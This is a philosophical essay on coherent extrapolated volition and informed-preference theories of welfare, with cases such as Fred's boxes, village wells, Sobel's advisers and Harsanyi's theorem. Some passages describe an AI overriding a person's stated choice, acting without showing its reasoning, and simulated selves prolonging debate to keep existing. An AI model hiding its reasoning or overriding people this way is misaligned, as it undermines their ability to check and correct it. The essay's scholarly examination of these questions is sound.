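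Both sides are partly right. Nobody holds a complete set of extrapolated values, but Fred already has the wish that makes box B the right one for him. We can reasonably call his request for box A an approximation, because it was a guess about how to get something he already wanted. If years of study would make him care about entirely different things, it is much harder to say what his present values approximate.

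A page on LessWrong gives the "true values" side a more careful theory. On this theory, asking what is right means asking for the result of a complicated calculation that starts from your present values and works out how they would change with more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding. Your present judgement can be wrong about that result. The page compares this to miscounting six apples on a table, which doesn't change how many there are.

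This would give Enoch the independent truth he asked for, since better conditions would have something to track. It also deals with drugs that change what you want. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right, because the calculation starts from the mind you actually have.

One objection is that people can sensibly ask whether what they would want after extrapolation is really good, which suggests that being good and being wanted after extrapolation are different things. The LessWrong page replies that they may be identical even if seeing this takes a lot of thought. A harder problem is deciding which changes of mind the calculation should include. A superintelligence might find a spinning pattern that changes people's values when they look at it, without giving them any argument. The page proposes using the standards we would endorse for telling valid arguments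 from things that merely change our minds. Once again, what the improved self wants counts because of something the present self accepts.

Yudkowsky answered "why care?" by saying that your brain produces your thoughts about what matters, and extrapolation works from that same brain. If one moral view were so obvious that every open-minded person would accept it, extrapolation would lead to it. This helps to show that extrapolation needn't leave out anything people care about, but it doesn't show that extrapolated wishes should take priority over actual ones, which come from the same brains.

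He was willing to call the answer he would give after extrapolation the right one. But he wrote that humanity's combined volition has "no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. So a person can accept that their own informed wishes matter and still reject the collective result.

### Informed but not ideal

Fumagalli defends the more modest position that the usual criticisms cast doubt on theories of welfare that use actual or ideal preferences, but that theories using informed preferences withstand them.

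One criticism is that if informed preferences are real attitudes, each of us must contain an inner rational agent who already has them, and psychologists have found no such agent. But if they are merely hypothetical, they may have too little connection to us to count. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fumagalli quotes, held that a self with a radically different brain is a different individual and can't judge Cowen's own welfare.

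Fumagalli answers that it is enough to specify what information and how much consistency a preference needs, and then see which preferences qualify, without finding a rational agent inside the person. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for example, count one option as better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. If people's choices between the two vary with irrelevant features of the situation, Bernheim and Rangel leave undecided which option is better for them, unless some of the choices are demonstrable mistakes.

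He also argues that informed and consistent preferences tend to serve people better. The person with the circular pizza preferences, for example, would pay a little to swap mushrooms for pineapple, a little more to swap pineapple for onions, and a little more to get back to mushrooms. They would end up with the pizza they started with and less money.

This is a good argument for correcting mistakes that keep people from achieving their own goals. It gives CEV only limited support, because Fumagalli doesn't defend ideal preferences and CEV's extrapolation goes well beyond informing people about the choice they face.

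Grill argues in *Respect for what?* (2015) that we should respect people's choices, their actual preferences and their "true" preferences, rather than look for just one thing to respect. He gives some priority to the true preferences. Harsanyi also used the word "true", but Grill uses it for preferences that the person already has.

To find a person's informed preferences, you take their actual preferences about whatever is at stake and check whether the world could satisfy them all together. If it can't, you drop as few as possible, and the weaker ones first. For example, Fred prefers box A to box B, and prefers having a diamond to not having it. Since the diamond is in B, he can't satisfy both preferences. Presumably he cares more about the diamond, so you drop his preference for A.

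Grill objects to full information because there is no limit to the facts a person could learn, and any of them might transform what they want. The result could be the preferences of "some very different, ideal person". His method only removes preferences and never adds any, so the result stays close to the actual person. But this means it can't credit the monk with a preference for gardening, even though he would love it. It also keeps some preferences that rest on errors. Someone who wants to stay indoors because of an imaginary storm can still stay indoors, so the preference counts as true.

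### When a friend still disagrees

Even if Fred's informed preference shows what is good for him, it doesn't follow that anyone may force it on him. Paternalism is interfering with people for their own good without their consent. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that an onlooker could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

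Grill agrees with Mill about pulling the man back but thinks Mill overlooks a reason against it. The man chose to cross, and our choices are part of who we are even when we make them by mistake. Suppose you pick one of two identical hummus wraps, and a colleague swaps it for the other. Your lunch is no worse, but the colleague has shown you some disrespect. So whoever hands Fred box B against his request has a good reason to do it and a reason not to. Telling him where the diamond is avoids the conflict.

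Actual preferences are often enough to justify stopping the man on the bridge, since he wants to stay alive far more than he wants to cross. Grill therefore adds a desperate man who believes that crossing is the only way to save his family, when in fact he can't save them even if he gets across. He may want to save them more than he wants to live, so if we went by his actual preferences, we would let him cross. Only the priority for true preferences explains why we should stop him, because no one can satisfy his wish to save his family.

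The method is more controversial when applied to religion. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and many also hope to live forever in a future paradise on earth. Grill believes this hope can't be fulfilled, so he removes it from their true preferences. He therefore sees some reason to give an unconscious Witness a transfusion despite an earlier refusal, though the refusal and the actual preference behind it still count against doing so. His conclusion depends on his own view that the religion is false. A Witness who applied the same method to a patient of another faith could reach the opposite result. Correcting someone's means looks neutral in the boxes case mainly because everyone can open the boxes and look.

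Yudkowsky argued that someone helping a friend, Fred, shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the helper should accept that, because humans are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of meddling in their lives "for their own good". Yudkowsky wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, though he notes that society makes exceptions, as with parents and children.

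Yudkowsky thought that an AI needs different precautions. Suppose the hunter-gatherer Fred is given a genie that starts to explain why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. When a friend defers to Fred, he usually just ends up with an empty box, but a very powerful machine that defers to him could leave him and everyone else dead.

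The genie example is a convincing argument against simple obedience, but it doesn't show that the AI may do whatever Fred's distant extrapolated self would want. The AI could refuse the fatal wish and leave the rest of his life alone. Yudkowsky's two reasons for restraint between friends concern human failings, so they wouldn't apply to an AI that predicted people perfectly and had no urge to meddle. But that AI would still be overriding Fred's choice, and on Grill's view this counts against intervening, however accurate the prediction.

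Infants are a harder case for anyone who wants the AI to follow each individual's own wishes. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human. An AI that extrapolated only what was in the baby's mind might turn the baby into a kind of super-infant. The idea that babies should grow up comes from their genes and their parents, so in this case he was willing to let other people's wishes count. He admitted that a later civilisation might think him wrong.

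He did want CEV to interfere less as people grew wiser. Once they understood enough for their decisions to match their volitions, their direct votes would replace the AI's guesses. But he also thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they might start consulting their volitions when they should be inventing their own philosophies. Fred can hear a friend's argument and still overrule the friend, but he couldn't do that with an AI that didn't show him its reasoning.

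## Is there a single answer to what a person would want if informed?

An AI that acts on Fred's informed wishes without showing him its reasoning needs to be right about what those wishes are. The question of which box to open has one right answer, because Fred would want box B however he learned that the diamond was there. On bigger questions, such as what kind of life to lead, Fred might want different things depending on what he learned, how he learned it and in what order. Then "what Fred would want if he knew more" describes several wishes, and someone has to choose between them or combine them.

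### Sobel's four objections

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that we can't define a person's good as what they would prefer with full information. He raised four objections to theories like Railton's, which relies on a fully informed adviser.

The first problem is that there are too many advisers. People's outlooks change over time, so a fully informed Fred aged twenty may give different advice from a fully informed Fred aged sixty, and picking one age seems arbitrary. Combining their advice would require some way to weigh one Fred's preferences against another's, which raises the problem of comparing different people's utilities again within a single person.

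The next two objections rest on Sobel's claims that you can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. For example, the monk has no conception of cooking or gardening for a living. To know what his life is like from the inside, an adviser would have to live it without any conception of the alternatives. The adviser couldn't do that while also comparing the three lives, because comparing them requires knowing about all three.

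Sobel thought amnesia was the most promising way around this. The adviser lives as a monk, a cook and a gardener in turn, forgetting each life before starting the next, and then regains all the memories. His second objection is that remembering a life alongside many others may be very different from living it. The adviser might find the monastery dull only because he also remembers the kitchen. His third is that the process might drive the adviser mad. We could insist on a sane adviser, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the monk to speak for him would go mad.

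The fourth objection is that the adviser might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Having known and experienced so much more, the adviser may see an ordinary life as we would see our own life after a severe brain injury. Death might sometimes be good advice, but Sobel worries that the adviser would be judging the life by how far it falls short of the adviser's own, rather than by whether it is worth living.

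Yudkowsky doubted that living a life always makes you a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, and he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather the AI work out how he would judge each possible experience by his present values, including how much he cares about his future selves getting what they want. This avoids the amnesia, but it doesn't help the monk much, because he formed his present values without any idea of gardening.

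On the fourth objection, Yudkowsky pointed out that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser who reacted this way would see a return to ordinary life as an enormous loss. He suggested converting such reactions into judgements about outcomes. The AI would have to do this anyway, because the reactions can make people's preferences circular. The adviser could then see that even modest improvements would delight the actual person. One of his readers suggested more simply that such an adviser should recommend raising the person to its own level. That deals with the adviser's contempt, as long as the person would want to become like the adviser.

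### Does the informed self still speak for you?

Connie Rosati, the other main critic of these theories, asked in a 1995 article why anyone should listen to their fully informed self. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she starts from the requirement that a person's good connect with what that person cares about. A self who has absorbed every fact about every possible life may have changed so much that its advice lacks this connection.

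Rosati also argues that full information theories identify a person with their current motivations, whereas people have ideals about what kind of person to be, and these may conflict with their motivations. If you dislike some of your own drives, you may not trust a self produced by giving those drives more information. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that we can count personal ideals among a person's motivations.

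In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with his friends is a waste of time. But he would like to care slightly less about seriousness and slightly more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does. If we work out what he would want if informed from his love of seriousness alone, we may get an even more solemn Giang, but if we also count his wish to change, we may get someone more like Gail.

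Beaulieu's reply and CEV's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" both bring Giang's ideal into the theory. But there are now two candidates for the informed Giang, and we still need a reason to prefer one. A wish about your own wishes is still a wish, and it isn't obvious that it should always take priority over your other wishes.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets another limit on the adviser. If a desire would be irrational given what you know, your informed self can't reasonably want you to have that desire unless it could reliably give you the information that would make the desire rational. This restricts the advice to desires you could rationally come to have, but it also excludes much of what CEV was meant to find, since Yudkowsky wanted to allow for wishes that would take years of education to explain.

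### Does the order of arguments matter?

An old objection to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that you might be able to convince people of almost anything by choosing the order in which they hear the arguments. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's everyday version, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is keen on cryptocurrency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you might have read Seneca years later and thought much less of him.

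The order in which people learn things can affect what they end up wanting, because one argument can change the standards by which they judge the next. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose there is also a memoir of a famine that regularly makes its readers more generous. Two people could read both books and end up with opposite values, because the one who read the memoir first may find the novel heartless, while the one who read the novel first may find the memoir manipulative.

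A defender of CEV replied that the effect of order is itself a fact, so the extrapolated readers would know about it. Most people dislike having values that depend on the order of arguments, so they would keep reflecting until their values were stable.

But suppose we tell both readers about the effect. The generous one learns that she would have become an egoist if she had picked up the novel first. She might start to doubt her values, or she might be relieved that she read the memoir first. The egoist can be equally relieved that he started with the novel. If both are relieved, they have stable values and know how they got them, but they still disagree. So the reply gives a reason to expect that people's values will become stable on reflection, but not that they will end up the same whatever the order. It also relies on people disliking that their values depend on the order in which they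 learn things, and some orders might weaken that dislike.

The reply works better when the order matters only because people forget things or get tired. A juror who can barely remember the first witness would do better with a transcript, and an extrapolated juror would remember everything. Nobody knows how much of the problem comes from forgetting and fatigue.

An AI could also try the arguments in many orders and act only on conclusions it reaches in all of them. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should act where the extrapolation converges. The same defender thought that no order of arguments could convince well-informed people that all life should be destroyed, which seems plausible. But the AI would get no guidance on questions where the order makes a difference, and these may include most of the questions people argue about.

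### Carlsmith on choosing a procedure

Even if order made no difference, someone would still have to decide what the extrapolation consists of. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with all of them.

One approach is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person values. Full information is the obvious candidate, but no human brain could hold it. Carlsmith therefore imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines like mirrors, and he can't explain its appeal to the ordinary Joe, who would rather have a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe says choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Joe knows he would agree if he went through the same process, but this doesn't tell him whether the process reveals something precious or just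 gives him alien values.

Full information also leaves a lot undecided. Galaxy Joe still has to settle conflicts between his intuitions and his principles, and facts about the world don't determine how much weight each should get. We can't test the procedure by whether it leads to true answers, because, as in Enoch's challenge, the view Carlsmith is examining leaves no independent truth to check them against.

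Another way is to use whatever procedure the person already endorses. But people may be as torn about how to reflect as they are about everything else. They may also endorse a bad procedure, such as one that locks in their current beliefs before they have learned much.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that the person's idealised self would endorse. This is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. The test is also too easy to pass. If a procedure turned Joe into a creature that cares only about paperclips, the creature would probably endorse the procedure because, in its view, it showed Joe how much paperclips matter.

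Carlsmith allows that the results may still agree in part. Hardly any plausible idealised Joe would devote his life to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for the actual Joe to do so. Beyond such cases, he thinks we should treat idealised selves as possible advisers. No procedure can decide for you which of them to trust, because making that choice is partly a way of creating your values.

This is a sensible attitude for a person deciding how to live. It is less helpful for an AI acting on Joe's behalf, because the AI or its designers then have to make the choice that Carlsmith wants to leave to Joe. One of his readers added that people who are unsure of their values have little to lose by deferring to an idealised self, whereas someone with firm convictions might lose something they think is worth fighting for.

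### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists face a version of this problem when people's choices contradict each other. Many use a method called preference purification, which treats some choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this method using a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. The experimenters offered some students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and offered to buy it back for the same sums. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The sellers were thinking about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one. The sellers' value was about 2.3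 times the choosers', within the range Yudkowsky gave for losses and gains.

More information probably wouldn't help here, since both groups could see the mug. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. We can't tell from this whether they "really" wanted the apple or the Mars bar.

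Infante and his co-authors argue that purification, unlike Fumagalli's theory, assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what the mug is worth, but the shell interferes with its choices. Nobody has explained, however, why such an agent should have a definite price for a mug. They accept that some cases are easier, such as when energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices. We can then assume that customers want to pay less, and treat a more expensive choice as a mistake. The two wells are a similarly easy case.

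Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks that purification doesn't need an inner agent. We can take purified preferences to be the ones a person ought to have, given their underlying desires. But she argues that even this often fails to give a definite answer, because the desires are too vague. Consider three equally priced flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
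| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

You might prefer D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. This is Condorcet's circle again, with size, commute and nature in place of the three groups of villagers. You already know everything about the flats, so more facts won't break the circle. If rationality requires you to give up one of these preferences, it doesn't determine which one. You may have to decide how much nature matters to you, and until you do, there may be no fact about which flat is best for you.

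Thoma concludes that economists should either leave such rankings open or admit they are using an outside standard of what is good for people. An AI would have the same options. If it gave you flat D and said you would want it if you thought clearly, it might be making the decision for you.

### Behaviour doesn't separate wants from mistakes

Even if there is a definite fact about what someone wants, the AI still has to discover it. Yudkowsky described how it might do this. The AI would build a model that predicts the person's decisions, separate their values from their beliefs, and then correct the beliefs, as with Fred and the boxes.

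In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to make this separation. A person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into choices, and many different pairs of the two produce exactly the same behaviour. Take a resident who walks to the contaminated well A every morning:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Which well would suit her |
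|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Sensibly, but she believes A is clean | B |
| Contaminated water | Sensibly, and she knows about A | A |
| Clean water | She knows about A and always does the opposite of what would help | B |
| Nothing in particular | Pure habit | Neither more than the other |

Watching her for longer doesn't settle which explanation is right, because we can always adjust the ones that fail to fit what she does. If she reads the report and switches to well B, the first explanation looks much better than the second, but we could still say that she wanted to drink from A before reading the report and from B afterwards, for no further reason. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if we know what she would do in every possible situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible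 one, or simpler.

In ordinary life, people deal with this by assuming that others are roughly like them. If she groans and holds her stomach, we assume she didn't want to be ill. That is very reasonable, but we can't derive the assumption from her behaviour. A brain scan would give us more evidence about how she reached her decision, but someone would still have to decide which parts of the process count as wants and which as errors.

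In the mug experiment, one AI might reasonably treat the sellers' dislike of losing things as a bias, while another might reasonably treat it as something the sellers care about. Both could predict every sale perfectly and still disagree about what the sellers would want if they made no mistakes.

### A parliament of possible selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson answered Sobel by proposing that an AI simulate several versions of each person, from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions would sit in a parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another. They took the idea of a parliament from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested one for people unsure which moral theory is right.

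This lets the AI consult Sobel's many advisers without needing them to agree. It also removes the need for amnesia, since no single adviser has to live every life. One version of the monk can speak for the monastery and another for the garden. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament doesn't clearly answer the fourth objection, because its members might still think the actual person would be better off dead.

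They also say that CEV has an easier task than the theories Sobel attacked. A theory that defines a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is meant to help an AI find out what is good for people, so it can be useful without being perfect. This is a fair point about the stranger cases, such as the adviser who goes mad, but it helps less when two well-informed versions of the same person disagree about something important and the AI has to act.

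The parliament has problems of its own. No member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the others. If most possible paths lead to madness, most randomly chosen members would be mad. Members simulated in detail might also be people, with a claim not to be switched off after the vote. One reader worried that members might pursue their own interests, for example by dragging out the debate to stay in existence or by pushing the actual person to become like them. Another asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when we don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between people.

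### How should several selves share one person's weight?

Suppose three residents have to decide whether the field by the river will become a temple or a nature reserve. The AI finds three possible informed versions of the first resident, all in favour of the reserve. It finds one version each of the second and third, and both want the temple. If every version gets a vote, the reserve wins 3 to 2. If every resident gets a vote, the temple wins 2 to 1. The first resident shouldn't have three times the influence of the others just because her future is harder to predict, so her three selves have to share one person's weight:

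u(x) = s₁v₁(x) + s₂v₂(x) + s₃v₃(x), where s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1

Here v₁(x) is how much her first possible self favours option x, and s₁ is that self's share. The total u(x) then goes into the weighted sum for the whole village like anyone else's preference.

The share each self gets can decide the result. Suppose two of her selves want the reserve, one wants the temple, and the other two residents are split. With equal shares, the reserve wins by 1⅔ to 1⅓. If the self who wants the temple has a share of 0.6, the temple wins by 1.6 to 1.4.

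Equal shares may be less neutral than they seem, because they depend on how the AI counts selves. The two selves who want the reserve might differ only in whether they ever took up chess. If the AI treats them as one self, the shares become a half each and the vote is tied. Weighting each self by how likely the person is to become it would avoid this, but the likelihoods may depend on chance events such as whom she meets. Giving more weight to the selves closest to her present outlook keeps the result recognisably hers, but it favours those who changed their minds least.

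Pettigrew takes up a similar problem within a single life. He proposes that people decide using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. In one example, Aneri is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. Conservation suits her present values. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then find it slightly more satisfying than she would now find conservation.

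Suppose conservation scores 7 by Aneri's present values, which she would keep in that job. Police work scores 3 by her present values and 8 by those she would have as a police officer. If her future self gets a share s of the weight and her present self gets the rest, police work scores 3(1 − s) + 8s, or 3 + 5s. This is more than 7 only if s is above 0.8, so Aneri should join the police only if she gives her future self more than four times the weight of her present one.

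Another of Pettigrew's examples gives a reason to be careful about relying on the preferences of future selves. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she won't wish she had waited. Her approval would come from the choice itself, and it seems a poor reason not to wait. Extrapolated selves may likewise approve of the process that produced them.

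Pettigrew's selves also differ from those in CEV in an important way. If Aneri joins the police, her future self will have to live with the job, which is a strong reason to give that self some weight. Most of the resident's extrapolated versions will never exist, so they have no lives to protect. They matter only as evidence of what is good for her, or because she would want to listen to them. That favours letting the resident influence the shares, even though Carlsmith's worries about actual attitudes apply here too.

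Sharing a vote among a person's conflicting selves also reduces her influence on a single question. If two of the resident's three selves favor the reserve, one opposes it, and each has an equal share, she adds only a third of a vote to the reserve's lead, while a resident with one settled view adds a whole vote to one side. This doesn't violate equal weight, since the divided resident's shares still add up to one. But, as with spread, people the AI knows little about may lose influence, in this case because it finds many conflicting versions of them.

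A parliament could reduce this loss by letting the selves trade. Suppose the village also has to decide where to build a school. If the self who wants the temple hardly cares about the school, and the other two care more about the school than the field, all three can agree to support the temple and vote together on the school. The resident then has a full vote on both questions. The AI would have to let everyone's selves trade, because otherwise a resident whose selves could trade would have more influence than an equally divided neighbour whose selves could only vote.

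## Can informed preferences get more weight without partiality?

A divided resident still has the same total weight as everyone else in the village. Someone who thinks knowledge deserves a larger say would instead give more weight to the residents who have read the report on well A. Yudkowsky refused to weight people by wisdom in CEV, but that doesn't settle whether every such rule is partial. A rule can ignore people's names and still give their preferences different weights, and in some cases that might even be the best way to serve everyone's good equally.

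Any rule of this kind has the form

W(x) = g(k₁)u₁(x) + g(k₂)u₂(x) + … + g(kₙ)uₙ(x)

where k₁ is how much person 1 knows, and g turns knowledge into weight in the same way for everybody. For the village, let k be 1 for residents who have read the report and 0 for the others. Doubling then means that g(0) = 1 and g(1) = 2.

### Does weighting by knowledge pass anonymity?

Suppose Ana has read the report and wants well B, while Ben hasn't read it and wants A. Ana adds 2 to the total for B, and Ben adds 1 to the total for A. If we swap their names, Ben has read the report and adds 2 to B, Ana hasn't and adds 1 to A, and B still wins 8 to 6. The same holds for any number of people and any g, because each person's term depends only on what they know and want, so swapping names reorders the terms without changing the sum.

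So weighting by knowledge satisfies anonymity, as long as each person's knowledge and preferences stay together. Social choice theorists usually work with a stricter version, in which people exchange only their votes. If Ana and Ben exchange votes but keep their knowledge, B gets 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 and A gets 5 + 2 = 7. The result is now a tie, so the rule fails the stricter test. To choose between the tests, we have to decide whether knowledge is a relevant difference between voters.

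The weaker test also allows rules that hardly anyone would call impartial. The same proof works if k stands for wealth instead of knowledge, or if the rule gives the tallest resident a weight of 1 and everybody else a weight of 0. Anonymity prevents a mayor from making a rule that gives his nephew two votes by name, but it allows a rule that gives two votes to anyone with a scar on their left hand, even if the mayor knows that only his nephew has one.

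We therefore need a reason to think that knowledge is a better ground for extra weight than money or height. In the village, an obvious reason is that someone who knows about the contamination is more likely to pick the well that is better for everyone. But this is a claim about what happens when informed people get more say, and it could be false if they differ from the others in some other way.

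### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, who wanted to sum everyone's true preferences, also gave the most famous argument for using a weighted sum at all, in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries, which are options whose results depend on chance. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato says that each person has a utility function and prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under that function.

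Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers use the theorem. Suppose an AI also chooses by expected utility. Suppose too that it prefers x to y whenever everyone does, and is indifferent whenever everyone is. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices, the AI's utility function must be

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

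where the weights are fixed numbers that don't depend on x.

In a case with two people, option P gives Ana a utility of 4 and Ben 0, and option Q gives Ana 0 and Ben 4. Tossing a coin between P and Q has an expected utility of 2 for each of them, and option R gives each of them 2 for certain. Both are indifferent between the coin toss and R, so the AI must be too. The AI uses expected utility, so it values the coin toss exactly halfway between P and Q, and it must therefore value R halfway between them as well.

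A rule that considers only the worst-off person can't do this, because it scores P and Q at 0 and R at 2. A weighted sum can, because it scores P at 4w₁, Q at 4w₂ and R at 2w₁ + 2w₂, which puts R halfway between P and Q whatever the weights are. Ana could have a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 100, or Ana could have all the weight and Ben none. The theorem therefore gives a reason to add up people's utilities, but doesn't determine how much each person should count.

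Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. In it, someone chooses for a society without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of being each one. If they are neutral about risk, they will pick the option with the highest average utility, and the average gives each of the n people a weight of 1/n.

This argument supports giving everyone's good the same weight, which is different from giving everyone an equal vote. Suppose you are about to become one of the ten villagers and have to choose how they will vote on the wells. All ten will drink contaminated water if votes are equal, but clean water if those who have read the report get double votes. You would choose the double votes, even though you will more likely be one of the six who don't get them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish the rule an AI uses to combine preferences from the goal the rule is meant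 to serve. They recommend choosing whichever rule best serves the goal, given what people actually know.

This is the best reason to think that equal consideration allows unequal weights. But the argument is easy here because you know the report is correct and that everyone wants clean water. If you suspected that the four would use their extra votes to make the other six pay for the new well, you might prefer equal votes.

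The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Suppose Ana and Ben both support digging a pit behind the school. Ana wants a pond and is sure the pit will fill with water. Ben wants somewhere to store grain and is sure it will stay dry. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to dig. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to a village where only four people have read the report. It fits much better once everyone has the same information, which is some reason to correct people's beliefs before adding up their wishes.

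### Equal weight needs a common scale

A rule that multiplies some people's preferences by 1 and other people's by 2 violates equal weight only if everyone's preferences are already on a common scale. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide such a scale.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, explain the difficulty for moral theories that score options on an interval scale. On such a scale, you can multiply all the numbers by any positive constant, or add the same amount to each, without changing what they represent, as when you convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The utility functions in Harsanyi's theorem are also on interval scales, so each person's unit is arbitrary.

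Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding what to do with the field by the river. In the table, Ben gives the temple 10, the open field 4 and the reserve 0. This means he would be just as happy with the open field for certain as with a 40% chance of the temple and a 60% chance of the reserve.

| | Reserve | Open field | Temple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 10 |
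| Total with Ben's numbers halved | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Total with Ben's numbers doubled | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Halving or doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change any choice he would make, since the open field is still 40% of the way from the reserve to the temple. But the open field wins with the original numbers, the reserve wins if we halve them, and the temple wins if we double them. Halving Ben's numbers has the same effect as halving his weight. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen reports that Sen, John Broome and John Weymark criticised the weights in Harsanyi's theorem for this reason, and argues that weights and utilities can often be separated if people don't follow expected utility.

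One common solution is to give each person's worst option 0 and their best option 10, as in the first two rows of the table. This treats someone who barely cares about the field as if they cared desperately. It can also penalise people for being informed. Suppose somebody proposes a tannery. Ben knows that it would poison the river, and he thinks the reserve is as far above the tannery as the temple is above the reserve. Ana knows nothing about tanneries and rates it 0, the same as the temple. Rescaling Ben's numbers to run from 0 to 10 gives the tannery 0, the reserve 5, the open field 7 and the temple 10. The reserve now beats the open field by 15 to 14. The tannery had no chance of winning, but because Ben knew how bad it was, his preferences among the other options count half as much as before.

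In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing people's utilities directly. He uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's just perceivable increment, the smallest difference in happiness a person can notice. If one such increment counts the same for everyone, we have a common unit. But some people may notice finer differences in their feelings than others, and it isn't obvious that they should count for more.

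Some comparisons are easy in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who finds wearing a mask slightly inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first didn't wear one. But they argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification, which the mathematics of utility can't provide.

Once we have chosen a scale, doubling the weight of informed people violates equal weight. We also have to check that it doesn't count their knowledge twice. A resident who has learned how dangerous well A is may already care much more about avoiding it, so her u is larger before we double it.

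### Mill's case for plural votes

The classic argument for giving more votes to people who know more is in Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill wanted to extend the vote to women and the working class, but he also wanted better-educated people to have more than one vote each. He argued that when two people disagree about business in which they have a joint interest, one of them has to give way. If one is wiser, he asked, is it more unjust for that person to give way or for the other to? He didn't apply this to private matters, where he thought people may follow their own opinion however much wiser someone else is.

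This gives a reason to treat knowledge differently from wealth. Knowledge improves a person's judgement about the shared business, while Mill thought people get rich more by accident than by merit. He called wealth a "supremely odious" basis for extra votes, but he was willing to keep existing advantages for the rich until a better test of education was available.

He thought it impossible to tell which of two individuals was wiser, but possible to get it roughly right for large groups. So he proposed giving extra votes to university graduates, members of the professions, and people in jobs that he thought required more intelligence. For example, a foreman would get more votes than a labourer. People would need to have done the job for perhaps three years, so that nobody took it just for the votes. He also insisted on voluntary examinations open to the poorest person in the country.

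Occupation and education are poor measures of knowledge about any particular question. A banker might know nothing about wells, while a labourer who has dug them for twenty years knows a great deal. Mill's argument about the two people in business supports giving more weight to the person who understands the issue better, who may not be the more educated one.

Mill also limited extra votes so that the people who held them could never outvote everyone else combined. In the village, this limit rules out doubling the weight of the informed residents' votes, which would save the residents from the contaminated water. B wins only if that weight is above 1.5, and then the four informed residents outvote the other six. With a weight of 1.4, they would lose by 5.6 votes to 6, but they could win by 6.6 to 5 if they persuaded one of the others. With equal votes, they would have to persuade two. This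 fits Mill's hope that no group would be strong enough to ignore arguments.

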